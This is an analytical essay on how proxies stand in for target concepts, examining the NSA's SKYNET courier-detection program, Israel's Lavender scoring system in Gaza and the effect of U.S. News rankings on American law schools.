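Vestner's forecast that armies will infer a person's role from behaviour has an early precedent at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In June 2012 its analysts presented slides on SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from the way their phones moved. The CIA had already found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier through his phone's calling patterns, according to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked them.

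The target concept was a courier, a person who carries messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The proxy came from metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where, but not what was said. The slides give figures for most steps, so readers can trace how the meaning of "courier" changed.

### Seven known phones

In the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), analysts started with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers and asked whether a program could find others that "behave similarly". They scanned about 55 million phone identifiers, covering every one that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. This differed from call chaining, in which analysts start from a suspect's phone and follow its contacts.

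For each phone, the analysts computed 80 features of its use and movement. The couriers travelled more than typical Pakistanis by one simple measure, the number of different network cells their phones had connected to. A second SKYNET presentation, which The Intercept also published, lists the sort of questions the analysts had in mind, such as who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they called on arrival. They also looked for frequent changes of SIM card, overnight trips, visits to airports and phones that only received calls.

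The analysts tested the program on each of the seven phones by training it on the other six and checking how high the remaining phone scored compared with ordinary phones. For the ordinary phones, they drew 100,000 at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption does little harm, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the sample would contain about two.

Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average. It worked badly. With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, it also flagged 20% of ordinary phones in one version and 43% in another, compared with 50% for random guessing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, also missed half the couriers but flagged only 0.18% of ordinary phones, or about 180 of the 100,000.

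### How travel entered the labels

Seven examples are very few for a learning system, so the analysts looked for more. They searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the phone numbers, and kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or about 8 phones in 100,000.

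A phone number in a report about a courier may belong to the courier, or to his brother or landlord. Filtering by travel may have been a sensible way to remove some of the bystanders, but it also removed any courier who seldom travelled and kept any bystander who travelled a lot. The program was supposed to learn how couriers travel from the phones labelled as theirs, but those labels now depended partly on how the phones travelled.

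The lower false alarm rate is still meaningful. The slides describe the added phones only as training data, and if the analysts kept testing with the original seven, the program did become better at separating most of those seven from ordinary phones. But another column of their results got worse.

| Training labels | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 500 already under surveillance | Top 100 already under surveillance |
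|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top of the list the hidden couriers appear. A courier in first place contributes 1, one in tenth place contributes 0.1, and the analysts average these contributions, so higher is better. After they added the new labels, the average fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The concluding slide lists the improved false alarm rate of 0.008% alongside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, the figure from before the change.

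The two measures can disagree because the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the middle-ranked of the seven couriers, whereas the mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the top-ranked ones. The figures are consistent with the program moving the middle courier up from about 180th place to about ninth and moving the best-ranked couriers down. With only seven phones, one or two slipping a few places could explain the whole fall in mean reciprocal rank. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the new labels did harm, though it does show that they did not improve every measure of finding known couriers.

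The analysts also judged the program by how many of its highest-scoring phones the agency already had under surveillance. There were 21 in the top 500, which led them to believe that they were "on the right track". Chance alone would have produced 0.64 on average, so the program was clearly finding phones that interested the NSA, but that group is much wider than couriers. The chance figure implies that about one Pakistani phone in 780 was under surveillance, or some 70,000 of the 55 million. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

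The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not under surveillance, and the slides report that the agency discovered many such phones with interesting travel patterns. Phones the agency was already watching thus counted as successes and the others as possible discoveries. Neither result could count against the program unless someone investigated the phone's owner by other means.

The analysts recognised that travelling like a courier was different from being one. They called their results preliminary, described the number of watched phones as "hopefully indicative" of good performance, and put "courier-like" in quotation marks when describing travel patterns. Still, by the end of the presentation they had used the way a courier travels to help choose the examples and the agency's existing suspicions to help grade the results.

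### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

Across all 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag 99,000 phones, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400. The number of people would be somewhat smaller, since some people own several phones. The share of flagged phones that belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are, and the slides give no estimate. If there were 1,000 couriers and the program found half of them, then at the lower rate it would flag 500 couriers' phones and 4,400 others, so about one in ten flagged phones would be a courier's.

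| Couriers among the 55 million | Share of flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.18% | Share at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. Wainer and Savage imagine a detector that is 99% accurate and a population of 300 million that includes 3,000 terrorists. The detector identifies 2,970 of the terrorists but also accuses almost three million innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is guilty. They admit they chose an extreme case for effect, and SKYNET's reported false alarm rate was more than a hundred times lower than their detector's.

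One in ten would be far better than choosing phones at random, which would find a courier about once in 55,000 attempts. Such a list might be very useful to an agency with time to investigate each phone, but an agency that treated every flagged owner as a courier would be wrong nine times out of ten. The analysts could also look only at the highest scores, as they did with the top 500, where the share of couriers might be greater. The slides do not include the number of couriers among those 500 owners.

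### The journalist on the list

One slide attributes a high-scoring phone to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The phone probably scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, but not necessarily among all 55 million. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also lists his job at Al Jazeera.

Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, and letters from bin Laden's house show that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said his job was to reach out to everybody and that he had published every interview he did. A reporter who travels to meet militants could easily produce the same phone records as someone who carries their messages.

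Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, which suggests that the government had a file on him before SKYNET flagged him. The slides contain no evidence for his supposed membership, and the NSA declined to explain it, so outsiders cannot rule out that the file contained more than his contacts. But if his contacts had put him on the watch list, the list and the phone records both reflected his work as a journalist, and their agreement would be little evidence that he was a member.

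Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) warn about a closely related problem in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*. Learning systems need many examples, but few terrorists are known, so it is tempting to add people from watch lists. Officials have wrongly marked many people on these lists as threats, and a system trained on the lists will repeat those mistakes. The paper does not discuss SKYNET, whose analysts took their extra labels from reports instead. The warning applies more directly to how the analysts checked their results, because they counted phones that officials had already chosen to watch.

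The slide lists Zaidan's employer, the fact that best explains his travels. Yet the analysts presented his phone as a finding and did not discuss whether it might be a false alarm. In their test, a high score for an ordinary Pakistani phone counted as an error. The same sort of result could count as a success once a high-scoring phone had a name and a watch-list number attached.

### What was wrong with the test

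In 2016 Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, severely criticized SKYNET on the technology website Ars Technica. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the agency's assessment was worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records.

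The slides say that the analysts held out each courier's phone before testing on it, so they did not make the mistake Ball described for the seven couriers. They may have made it for the ordinary phones, since the slides do not say whether the 100,000 phones used for testing were different from those used for training. A random forest tends to give a low score to a phone that was labelled innocent in its training data, so reusing those phones would make the false alarm rate look lower than it was.

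Holding out one phone at a time also has limits. If two of the seven belonged to people who travelled together, the program could find one because it had trained on the other, and it might still miss a courier from a different network. The analysts also compared several methods using the same seven phones, so part of the winner's advantage may have been luck. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. The slides support this milder version of his criticism well.

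The results also depended on which ordinary phones the analysts compared with the couriers' phones. An earlier version of the averaging method had an equal error rate of 10% to 20%, meaning the error rate when the program misses couriers as often as it raises false alarms. According to the slides, it performed much worse once the analysts compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Part of its earlier success may therefore have come from distinguishing Pakistani phones from foreign ones.

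### From a score to a strike

Much of the alarm about SKYNET came from the fear that a high score could get someone killed. The United States was already carrying out "signature strikes", which targeted unidentified men on the basis of their behaviour, unlike "personality strikes", in which the attackers know whom they intend to kill. Signature strikes made up the vast majority of its drone attacks, according to *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013).

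Some signatures are much more closely related to fighting than others. Heller concludes that some signature strikes clearly respect the distinction between fighters and civilians, while others violate it or require evidence the United States is unlikely to have beforehand. According to CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank, he examined 14 kinds of strike and considered two legally justified: attacks on unknown people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds. Officials gave reporters examples such as training camps, according to Common Dreams (2013), but one official described the policy as a "reasonable man" standard. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was a male between 20 and 40, and that one person's combatant might be another's "chump who went to a meeting".

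Two such strikes in 2015 turned out very differently. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, describes a June strike in Yemen that American forces based on patterns of suspected militant activity, without knowing who was there. It killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. In January of that year, a strike in Pakistan had hit a compound that intelligence officials had judged with "high confidence" to be in use by al-Qaeda. It killed four suspected militants and two Western hostages.

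No one has shown that either case involved SKYNET. People often connect the program to drone strikes through a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, in a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014. His opponent, the law professor David Cole, had quoted a former NSA lawyer's statement that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life" (Just Security, *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*). Hayden agreed and said, "We kill people based on metadata," but added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." ABC News took "this metadata" to mean the records of Americans' calls, which Hayden then said the NSA could search only under strict limits (*Ex-NSA Chief*, 2014).

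So Hayden confirmed that metadata played a part in killings abroad, and denied only that the government used its domestic records that way. He did not say that a program's score was enough to choose a target. Metadata can help locate the phone of someone officials have already decided to kill, the use The Intercept had reported two months earlier. Statewatch's *USA* quotes that report as saying that electronic surveillance had become "the primary method to locate targets". SKYNET was meant to do something more difficult and work out from the phone what sort of person its owner was.

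In *The Guardian*, Martin Robbins challenged both The Intercept and Ars Technica on whether and how officials had used SKYNET's results to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls this the most helpful part of his reply and says the program probably did not choose targets alone. It was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders consulted. There is still no public evidence that a score alone led to a strike, so the false alarm rate multiplied by 55 million should not be called a death toll. The government also has not disclosed how much weight a score carried when analysts combined it with other information.

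### Conduct, association and resemblance

A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends on what that person does. Metadata analysis looks at people's links to one another and at statistical patterns in their behaviour. The Just Security article's main concern is that, if commanders come to rely on this analysis, a standard based on membership or social association may gradually replace the test of conduct in practice. Governments would also be spending far more on finding targets than on confirming that people are civilians, so the means of checking would not keep up.

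SKYNET's analysts chose to look for phones whose use resembled the couriers' rather than trace contacts from known suspects, so they measured similarity more than association. Someone could score highly without ever having spoken to a member of al-Qaeda. This makes the concern more serious in one respect, because even people who avoid dangerous company can't know whether their journeys resemble a courier's. The law of armed conflict is meant to let civilians know which acts will expose them to attack, and Just Security observes that they get no such warning about sharing a phone or travelling to a nearby city.

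Travelling is also a form of conduct, but it does not harm anyone. Even a perfect courier detector would leave the legal question open, because a man who carries family letters for an al-Qaeda leader may travel in exactly the same way as a man who carries orders for an attack. A commander would still need to know what part a particular courier played in the fighting.

Just Security sees no reason to treat metadata as inherently different from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong, and does not claim that using metadata as evidence is unlawful. Its argument is about what might happen over time, and the published documents neither confirm nor refute it. They show that NSA analysts used similarity in travel to help decide whom to label a courier, but not that military lawyers accepted this similarity as proof that someone was a lawful target.

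### Hitting a target and identifying one

American officials often defended drones by pointing to their accuracy. In 2012 John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, argued that perhaps no earlier weapon had so effectively distinguished terrorists from innocent civilians. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, replies that such claims confuse hitting what operators aim at with correctly identifying a legitimate target, which better aim cannot improve.

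The January 2015 strike in Pakistan illustrates her distinction, since a missile could hit the right building exactly and still kill two hostages inside it. With SKYNET's lower false alarm rate and 1,000 couriers, a force that attacked every flagged phone and never missed would still attack the wrong person nine times in ten. Nobody has shown that any force did this, but the example shows that the two kinds of accuracy need to be measured separately.

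Suchman supports her argument with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 52 (1.6%) as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It classed the other 2,565, more than three-quarters of the dead, as "other". The figures are evidence that outsiders did not know who most of the dead were, which also makes Brennan's claim hard to verify. They do not give an error rate, because many of the people classed as "other" may have been low-ranking fighters.

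She also argues that more automation can only make such operations worse. She was writing about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses machine learning to label objects in drone video. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This contradicts the promise of greater accuracy but does not prove that the software caused the increase. As Suchman notes, in March 2017 the US government exempted parts of Somalia from rules meant to prevent civilian casualties, and American air strikes became more frequent in the same period.

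A government that wants to know how often it misidentifies people has to investigate whom it has killed and tell the analysts who suggested the targets. The national security blog emptywheel argues that the United States almost certainly did not do this for the NSA's phone matching, partly because the CIA often had no informants who could tell it exactly who had died. This is an inference that no published document confirms or rules out. Reporting the results back would also have helped only if the records were accurate. If officials had recorded an unidentified dead man as a combatant because he was of military age, the match would have counted as correct.

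## Lavender: scoring the population of Gaza

Nobody has shown that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike, but six Israeli intelligence officers have described something close to that in Gaza, during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The officers spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), and The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) is also based on their accounts.

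### What the officers described

The officers said that Lavender, a system built by the Israeli military's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak.

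In earlier wars the military had reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders. Analysts built a case against each commander, and, according to The Guardian, a legal adviser approved it. After 7 October, the officers said, the military decided to treat every member of the armed wings as a target, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of them were because, according to a senior officer called B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

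About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and judged 90% of them correct. Commanders then approved its use without requiring further investigation of each junior suspect. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women. This check could not catch a man marked by mistake, such as a baker or nurse.

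The Israeli military used other software alongside Lavender. One program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of marked people and alerted officers when those people came home, where the air force could bomb them. Another, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggested buildings to attack. It produced up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts had found about 50 a year, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute.

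The officers' accounts leave some doubt about how long this lasted. One officer, E., recalled that the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two, but the others dated the approval to about that time.

### What the military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this testimony. In an official account updated in October 2026, the IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). The military also answered its critics point by point in a statement reproduced in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026).

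| Subject | Officers' testimony | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | Scores, and from them a list of people to attack | A database for analysts, not a list of approved targets |
| Check on a junior suspect | About 20 seconds, to confirm that he is male | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an authorised officer |
| Civilian deaths accepted in advance | A fixed allowance, at times 15 or 20 per junior suspect | A separate assessment for each strike, never an automatic allowance |

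Many of the military's denials concern its rules, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts may be partly true, because officers can take shortcuts that their orders forbid. The statement that AI has never "independently selected targets" could also be true if a person approved each of the system's choices in 20 seconds. But the two sides contradict each other on whether an analyst examined the evidence against each suspect.

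The military says that the witnesses its critics cite mostly knew only the early intelligence stages and guessed about the rest. This is a fair objection to the witnesses' claims about how commanders approved strikes, but a weaker one to their claims about Lavender, because they worked on the stage that identified suspects.

The IDF also told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined. In it, Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology, but could not establish when or where the military used it in the war.

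### Learning from a list of known members

Human Rights Watch identified the method in the presentation as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, such as militants and civilians. An intelligence agency has a list of people it believes to be militants, but no list of confirmed civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning uses the listed people as positive examples and treats everyone else as an unknown mixture of militants and civilians.

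Let *x* be the data about a person, *y* = 1 if the person is a militant, and *s* = 1 if the person is on the agency's list. Training can teach a model only *P*(*s* = 1 | *x*), the chance that someone with such data is on the list. If everyone on the list really is a militant, then

*P*(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*) × *P*(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*).

The last term is the share of militants with data *x* whom the agency has already listed. The basic version of the method assumes that this share is the same number, *c*, for every kind of militant, as though the agency had drawn its list at random from all of them. In that case

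*P*(*y* = 1 | *x*) = *P*(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*.

Suppose 1,000 people use their phones in a certain way, 200 of them are militants, and the agency has listed a quarter of all militants. It will have listed about 50 of these 1,000 people, so the model learns a 5% probability that such a person is listed. Dividing by 0.25 gives 20%, the correct share of militants in the group, even though nobody confirmed that anyone was a civilian.

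B.'s testimony is a reason to doubt that the list resembled a random draw. If Israel had tracked senior men and not junior ones, its list would mostly show how senior men behave. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each include 200 militants, of whom the agency has listed half in the first group and 5% in the second. It would then have listed 110 of the 400 militants overall, a share of 0.275. The formula would put the chance that a person is a militant at 36% in the first group and less than 4% in the second, although the true figure is 20% in both.

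Civilians on the list cause a different error. Suppose 1,000 people have the phone habits of rescue workers, and 20 of them are militants. The agency lists five of the militants and also, by mistake or by choice, 100 of the rescue workers. The model learns that someone with these habits has a 10.5% chance of being on the list. If its designers still believe they have listed a quarter of all militants, they will multiply by four and calculate a 42% chance that such a person is a militant, when the true chance is 2%. As with arrest labels, testing the model on other names from the same list would not expose the error.

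The features can also change meaning. In a 2021 book, Unit 8200's commander recommended a "target machine" much like Lavender and gave frequent changes of phone or address as examples of suspicious signs. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Bombing also forces people to move, so a sign that singled out a few people in peacetime could apply to much of the population a month later.

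Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, calls Lavender's output a statistical "likeness" to a few confirmed cases. He and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock published a paper on the system in June 2026 and discussed it in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). In the interview, Woodcock described the score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group. A score that measures likeness may not separate members from people who are only close to the group, such as a militant's brother.

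### Who counted as a Hamas operative

Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so its payroll included police officers and civil defence staff, who put out fires and dig people out of rubble. B. told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times the military used a broader definition, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

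A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The team included civil defence workers in the training data, along with other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. He argued that even if one considered these workers legitimate targets, training the system on them was dangerous because it would then mark other people who communicated as civilians do.

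Lowering the threshold and broadening the training examples both enlarge Lavender's list, but in different ways. A lower threshold accepts people who resemble the examples less closely, so Lavender finds more militants and also marks more bystanders. Broader examples change the kind of person it searches for, so a score of 80 no longer means what it did before. The officers described both changes. B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold while superiors shouted at them to bring more.

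The +972 article gives two explanations for why Lavender marked police and civil defence workers. In one passage, it marked them by mistake because their communications resembled a militant's. In B.'s account, it marked them because the military had widened its definition. Whether marking a policeman counted as an error could therefore depend on the definition in force at the time, and the system's accuracy could improve without any change in whom it marked.

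According to the military, the written rule did not change. It allows analysts to identify as targets only members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. Under that rule, a policeman or firefighter does not qualify just by working for the Hamas government. If the testimony is accurate, the redefinition took place in the training data and the settings, while the written rule kept the older meaning. The redefinition was also incomplete, because at least two of the people involved could still see that the system was selecting the wrong kind of person.

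The lawyer Emelie Andersin considers this widening a breach of the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. In *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), she acknowledges that the reports are limited and hard to verify, and recommends that commanders learn how such systems work and take enough time to check their suggestions. In a Lieber Institute post based on that article, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she argues that a 20-second check of a target's sex could never satisfy the law, even if officers relied on it only occasionally. Woodcock and Rehak go further, concluding that using software like Lavender leads to systematic violations.

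Human Rights Watch objects to scoring a whole population for suspicion because it undermines the legal presumption that a person is a civilian. It also notes that Israeli authorities have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If the military used similarly broad definitions to train Lavender, the system would learn them. Human Rights Watch describes this as a risk and has no evidence that members of those organisations were in the training data.

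### What the 10% error rate measured

The well-known 10% error rate comes from the sample that intelligence staff checked by hand. Neither article explains what evidence the staff used or whether they could see Lavender's scores. If they worked from the same intercepted calls as the system, their agreement with it would be only weak evidence that it was right.

The definition of a correct identification could affect the measured accuracy much more than the sample size. With 300 people, chance would usually move the result by no more than three or four percentage points. The +972 article describes the sample as showing 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but then describes the other 10% as people who did not belong to the military wing. A police officer employed by Hamas is affiliated with it but does not belong to its military wing. If the checkers accepted 270 names out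 of 300, and 45 of those were police officers and rescue workers, Lavender would be 90% accurate at finding people linked to Hamas and 75% accurate at finding fighters.

The peak figure does not show which definition they used. If 90% of the 37,000 marks were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. Before the war, the US and Israel put the membership of Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000, according to The Guardian. Members of Islamic Jihad and wartime recruits could account for the difference, and so could a broader definition of membership.

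The sample also measured errors only at the threshold in use when the staff drew it. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so the error rate was probably higher when officers lowered the threshold. Even a correct mark could lead to the wrong man's death. B. said most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the air force then bombed at home with his family. Nobody has said whether the 10% included such cases.

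One source said that the military treated mistakes "statistically", and that officers who could not be sure about a particular man went ahead because the figures were good enough overall. By this account, the military still regarded a wrongly marked man as an error, but it had accepted a certain number of errors in advance and stopped looking for individual ones. Vestner expects armies to do much the same with fixed thresholds of doubt.

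### How the dead were classified

In 2025 Emma Graham-Harrison and Yuval Abraham reported on a classified Israeli military database of dead fighters. According to an article about Lavender that Basic Glitch reposted on a discussion forum, they found that only about 9,000 (17%) of the 53,000 Palestinians killed in Gaza by May of that year were combatants. The military said the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

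The article's inference that the other 83% were civilians follows only if the database contained every dead fighter, and an army will miss some whose bodies it never identifies. The figure could also be too low, because analysts may have entered some civilians among the 9,000 as fighters on the basis of a Lavender score. Even so, the database suggests that the military recorded far fewer dead fighters than it would have if it had counted every dead man as an enemy.

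Public statements could be far broader. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article that accuses Israel of genocide, writes that Israeli officers reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000 in January 2026, and that the deputy chief of staff called all of the dead "terrorists". Taken literally, this would redefine everyone killed as a terrorist and leave no civilian deaths to record. The label cannot be true of all the dead, because the UN figures that Andersin cites include more than 18,000 children among 64,656 dead, or 28%. It also contradicts the military's statement that its directives clearly distinguish fighters from civilians.

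A strike can be wrong without any such change of category. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, among other failures, and people can recognise the mistake without redefining "school" or "soldier".

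### What people decided and what the software changed

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), the documentary says that Israeli targeting decisions routinely allowed for mass civilian deaths. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. That is more sources than the six officers from 2024, but the new evidence is not wholly independent of the old, because the directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier articles.

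Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, argue that the killing of civilians was intentional, and that the presence of a wanted man in a house was often incidental. One officer told them he had understood that "the objective is to destroy". If they are right, a drifting definition of "Hamas operative" explains less than it seems to, because a wide definition would have served a goal different from the one the military stated.

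The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* replies that calculating collateral damage is not evidence of targeting civilians, since the law requires commanders to estimate it. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in the article, says that software can reduce the harm, for example by finding a direction of attack that leads away from the building next door. But an army can use the same estimate to avoid civilian deaths or to check that the deaths stay within a generous limit. The article recognises that the more important dispute is over the limits the military set and the reliability of its estimates.

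In the officers' accounts, people made the most important choices. They extended the target list to the lowest ranks, decided to attack men at home, chose the training examples and set how long to spend on each name. Ben Daniel recounts an Israeli newspaper report of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there were not 5,000. When he was told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

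Ben Daniel concludes that AI supplied the means for killing on this scale and made it look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. GRIP is more cautious, noting that the destruction might have been the same without AI and that nobody can know. The prime minister's reported answer supports that caution, because it suggests the government was willing to bomb without targets and so did not need software to find them.

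The testimony better supports a narrower claim, that scoring everyone made the category easier to change. When analysts investigated each suspect, a broader definition gave them more work, and someone had to make the case that a particular policeman was a fighter. With a score for everyone, an officer could add thousands of people by lowering a threshold. Another of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision to make at his level.

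B. also recalled that the software made the decisions easier because the machine "did it coldly". B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### The case for better distinction

B.'s comparison contains a serious argument for such tools, which is that grieving, frightened or exhausted soldiers make mistakes that a program would not. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters also expect faster processing and pattern recognition to reduce human error and civilian harm. Lauren Spink, who works to protect civilians at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, thinks AI could help armies improve their record on civilian harm, provided that humans remain accountable (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

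*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains how this might work. Software can search far more intelligence than an analyst can, including evidence that a suspect is the wrong man. It can also rate the certainty of each identification, and an army can then set a high threshold and require confirmation from another kind of source. Planners can compare the likely effects of different weapons and times of attack, and cancel a strike if no option is acceptable. Andersin likewise accepts that facial recognition can help soldiers identify people more accurately in suitable conditions, though it can establish only who someone is, not whether he has surrendered.

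These benefits depend on how an army uses the tool. A list of 50 suspects with one in five wrong contains 10 mistakes, while a list of 37,000 with one in ten wrong contains 3,700. The longer list has a lower error rate but puts far more innocent people in danger. RUSI judges that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, and blames human choices for any failure of accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

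Article 36 answers that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars, where armies have so far tended to launch more attacks with little human evaluation. This is a strong reason to demand evidence before armies adopt such systems, but it does not rule out that a careful army could use them well. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they test it.

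Testing would have to continue after each strike. RUSI found no sign that the military was learning from its strikes, and suggested that the military either did not recognise the deaths of innocent people as errors or was indifferent to them. The military denies this and says its assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Its statement does not give the number of incidents in which analysts had mistaken a civilian for a fighter, or the reviewers' definition of a fighter.

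## University rankings and the people who come to believe them

The people whom SKYNET and Lavender scored did not know their scores, so they could not try to change them. American law schools do know their rankings, which *U.S. News & World Report* has published every year since 1990 and which applicants, employers, donors and university presidents read. The target concept is a good legal education, and the proxy is a school's place on a single list. But a good legal education may mean one thing to an applicant who hopes to join a corporate firm in New York and another to one who wants to defend tenants in her home town.

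The magazine's formula combines surveys of each school's reputation with figures about its students, graduates and resources. Until 2023 the surveys, sent to academics, lawyers and judges, carried 40% of the weight. A dean can do little about reputation within a year, but can more easily change the incoming class's undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores, and the share of graduates with jobs.

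The LSAT figure is a median, so it depends only on the middle score. In a class of 101, the median is at least 165 if 51 students score 165 or more, whatever the other 50 score. An admissions officer who cares only about the ranking has good reason to offer a scholarship to someone with 165 instead of someone with 164, but no reason to prefer someone with 164 to someone with 150.

### What the schools changed

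In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder studied rankings as a case of reactivity, people's tendency to behave differently because someone is measuring them. They relied mainly on long interviews. By the time they published their book *Engines of Anxiety* in 2016, they had interviewed more than 200 law students, deans and other administrators, and studied online discussions among applicants.

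Their interviewees described schools moving money toward whatever the formula counted. Scholarships that had gone to students in need went to students with high test scores, and schools printed glossy brochures for the academics who would fill in the reputation survey. Some schools moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes, because for years the magazine counted only full-time students. Some hired their own graduates for short periods to count them as employed. Careers advisers tracked down former students to ask whether they had work, which left less time for helping current students find it.

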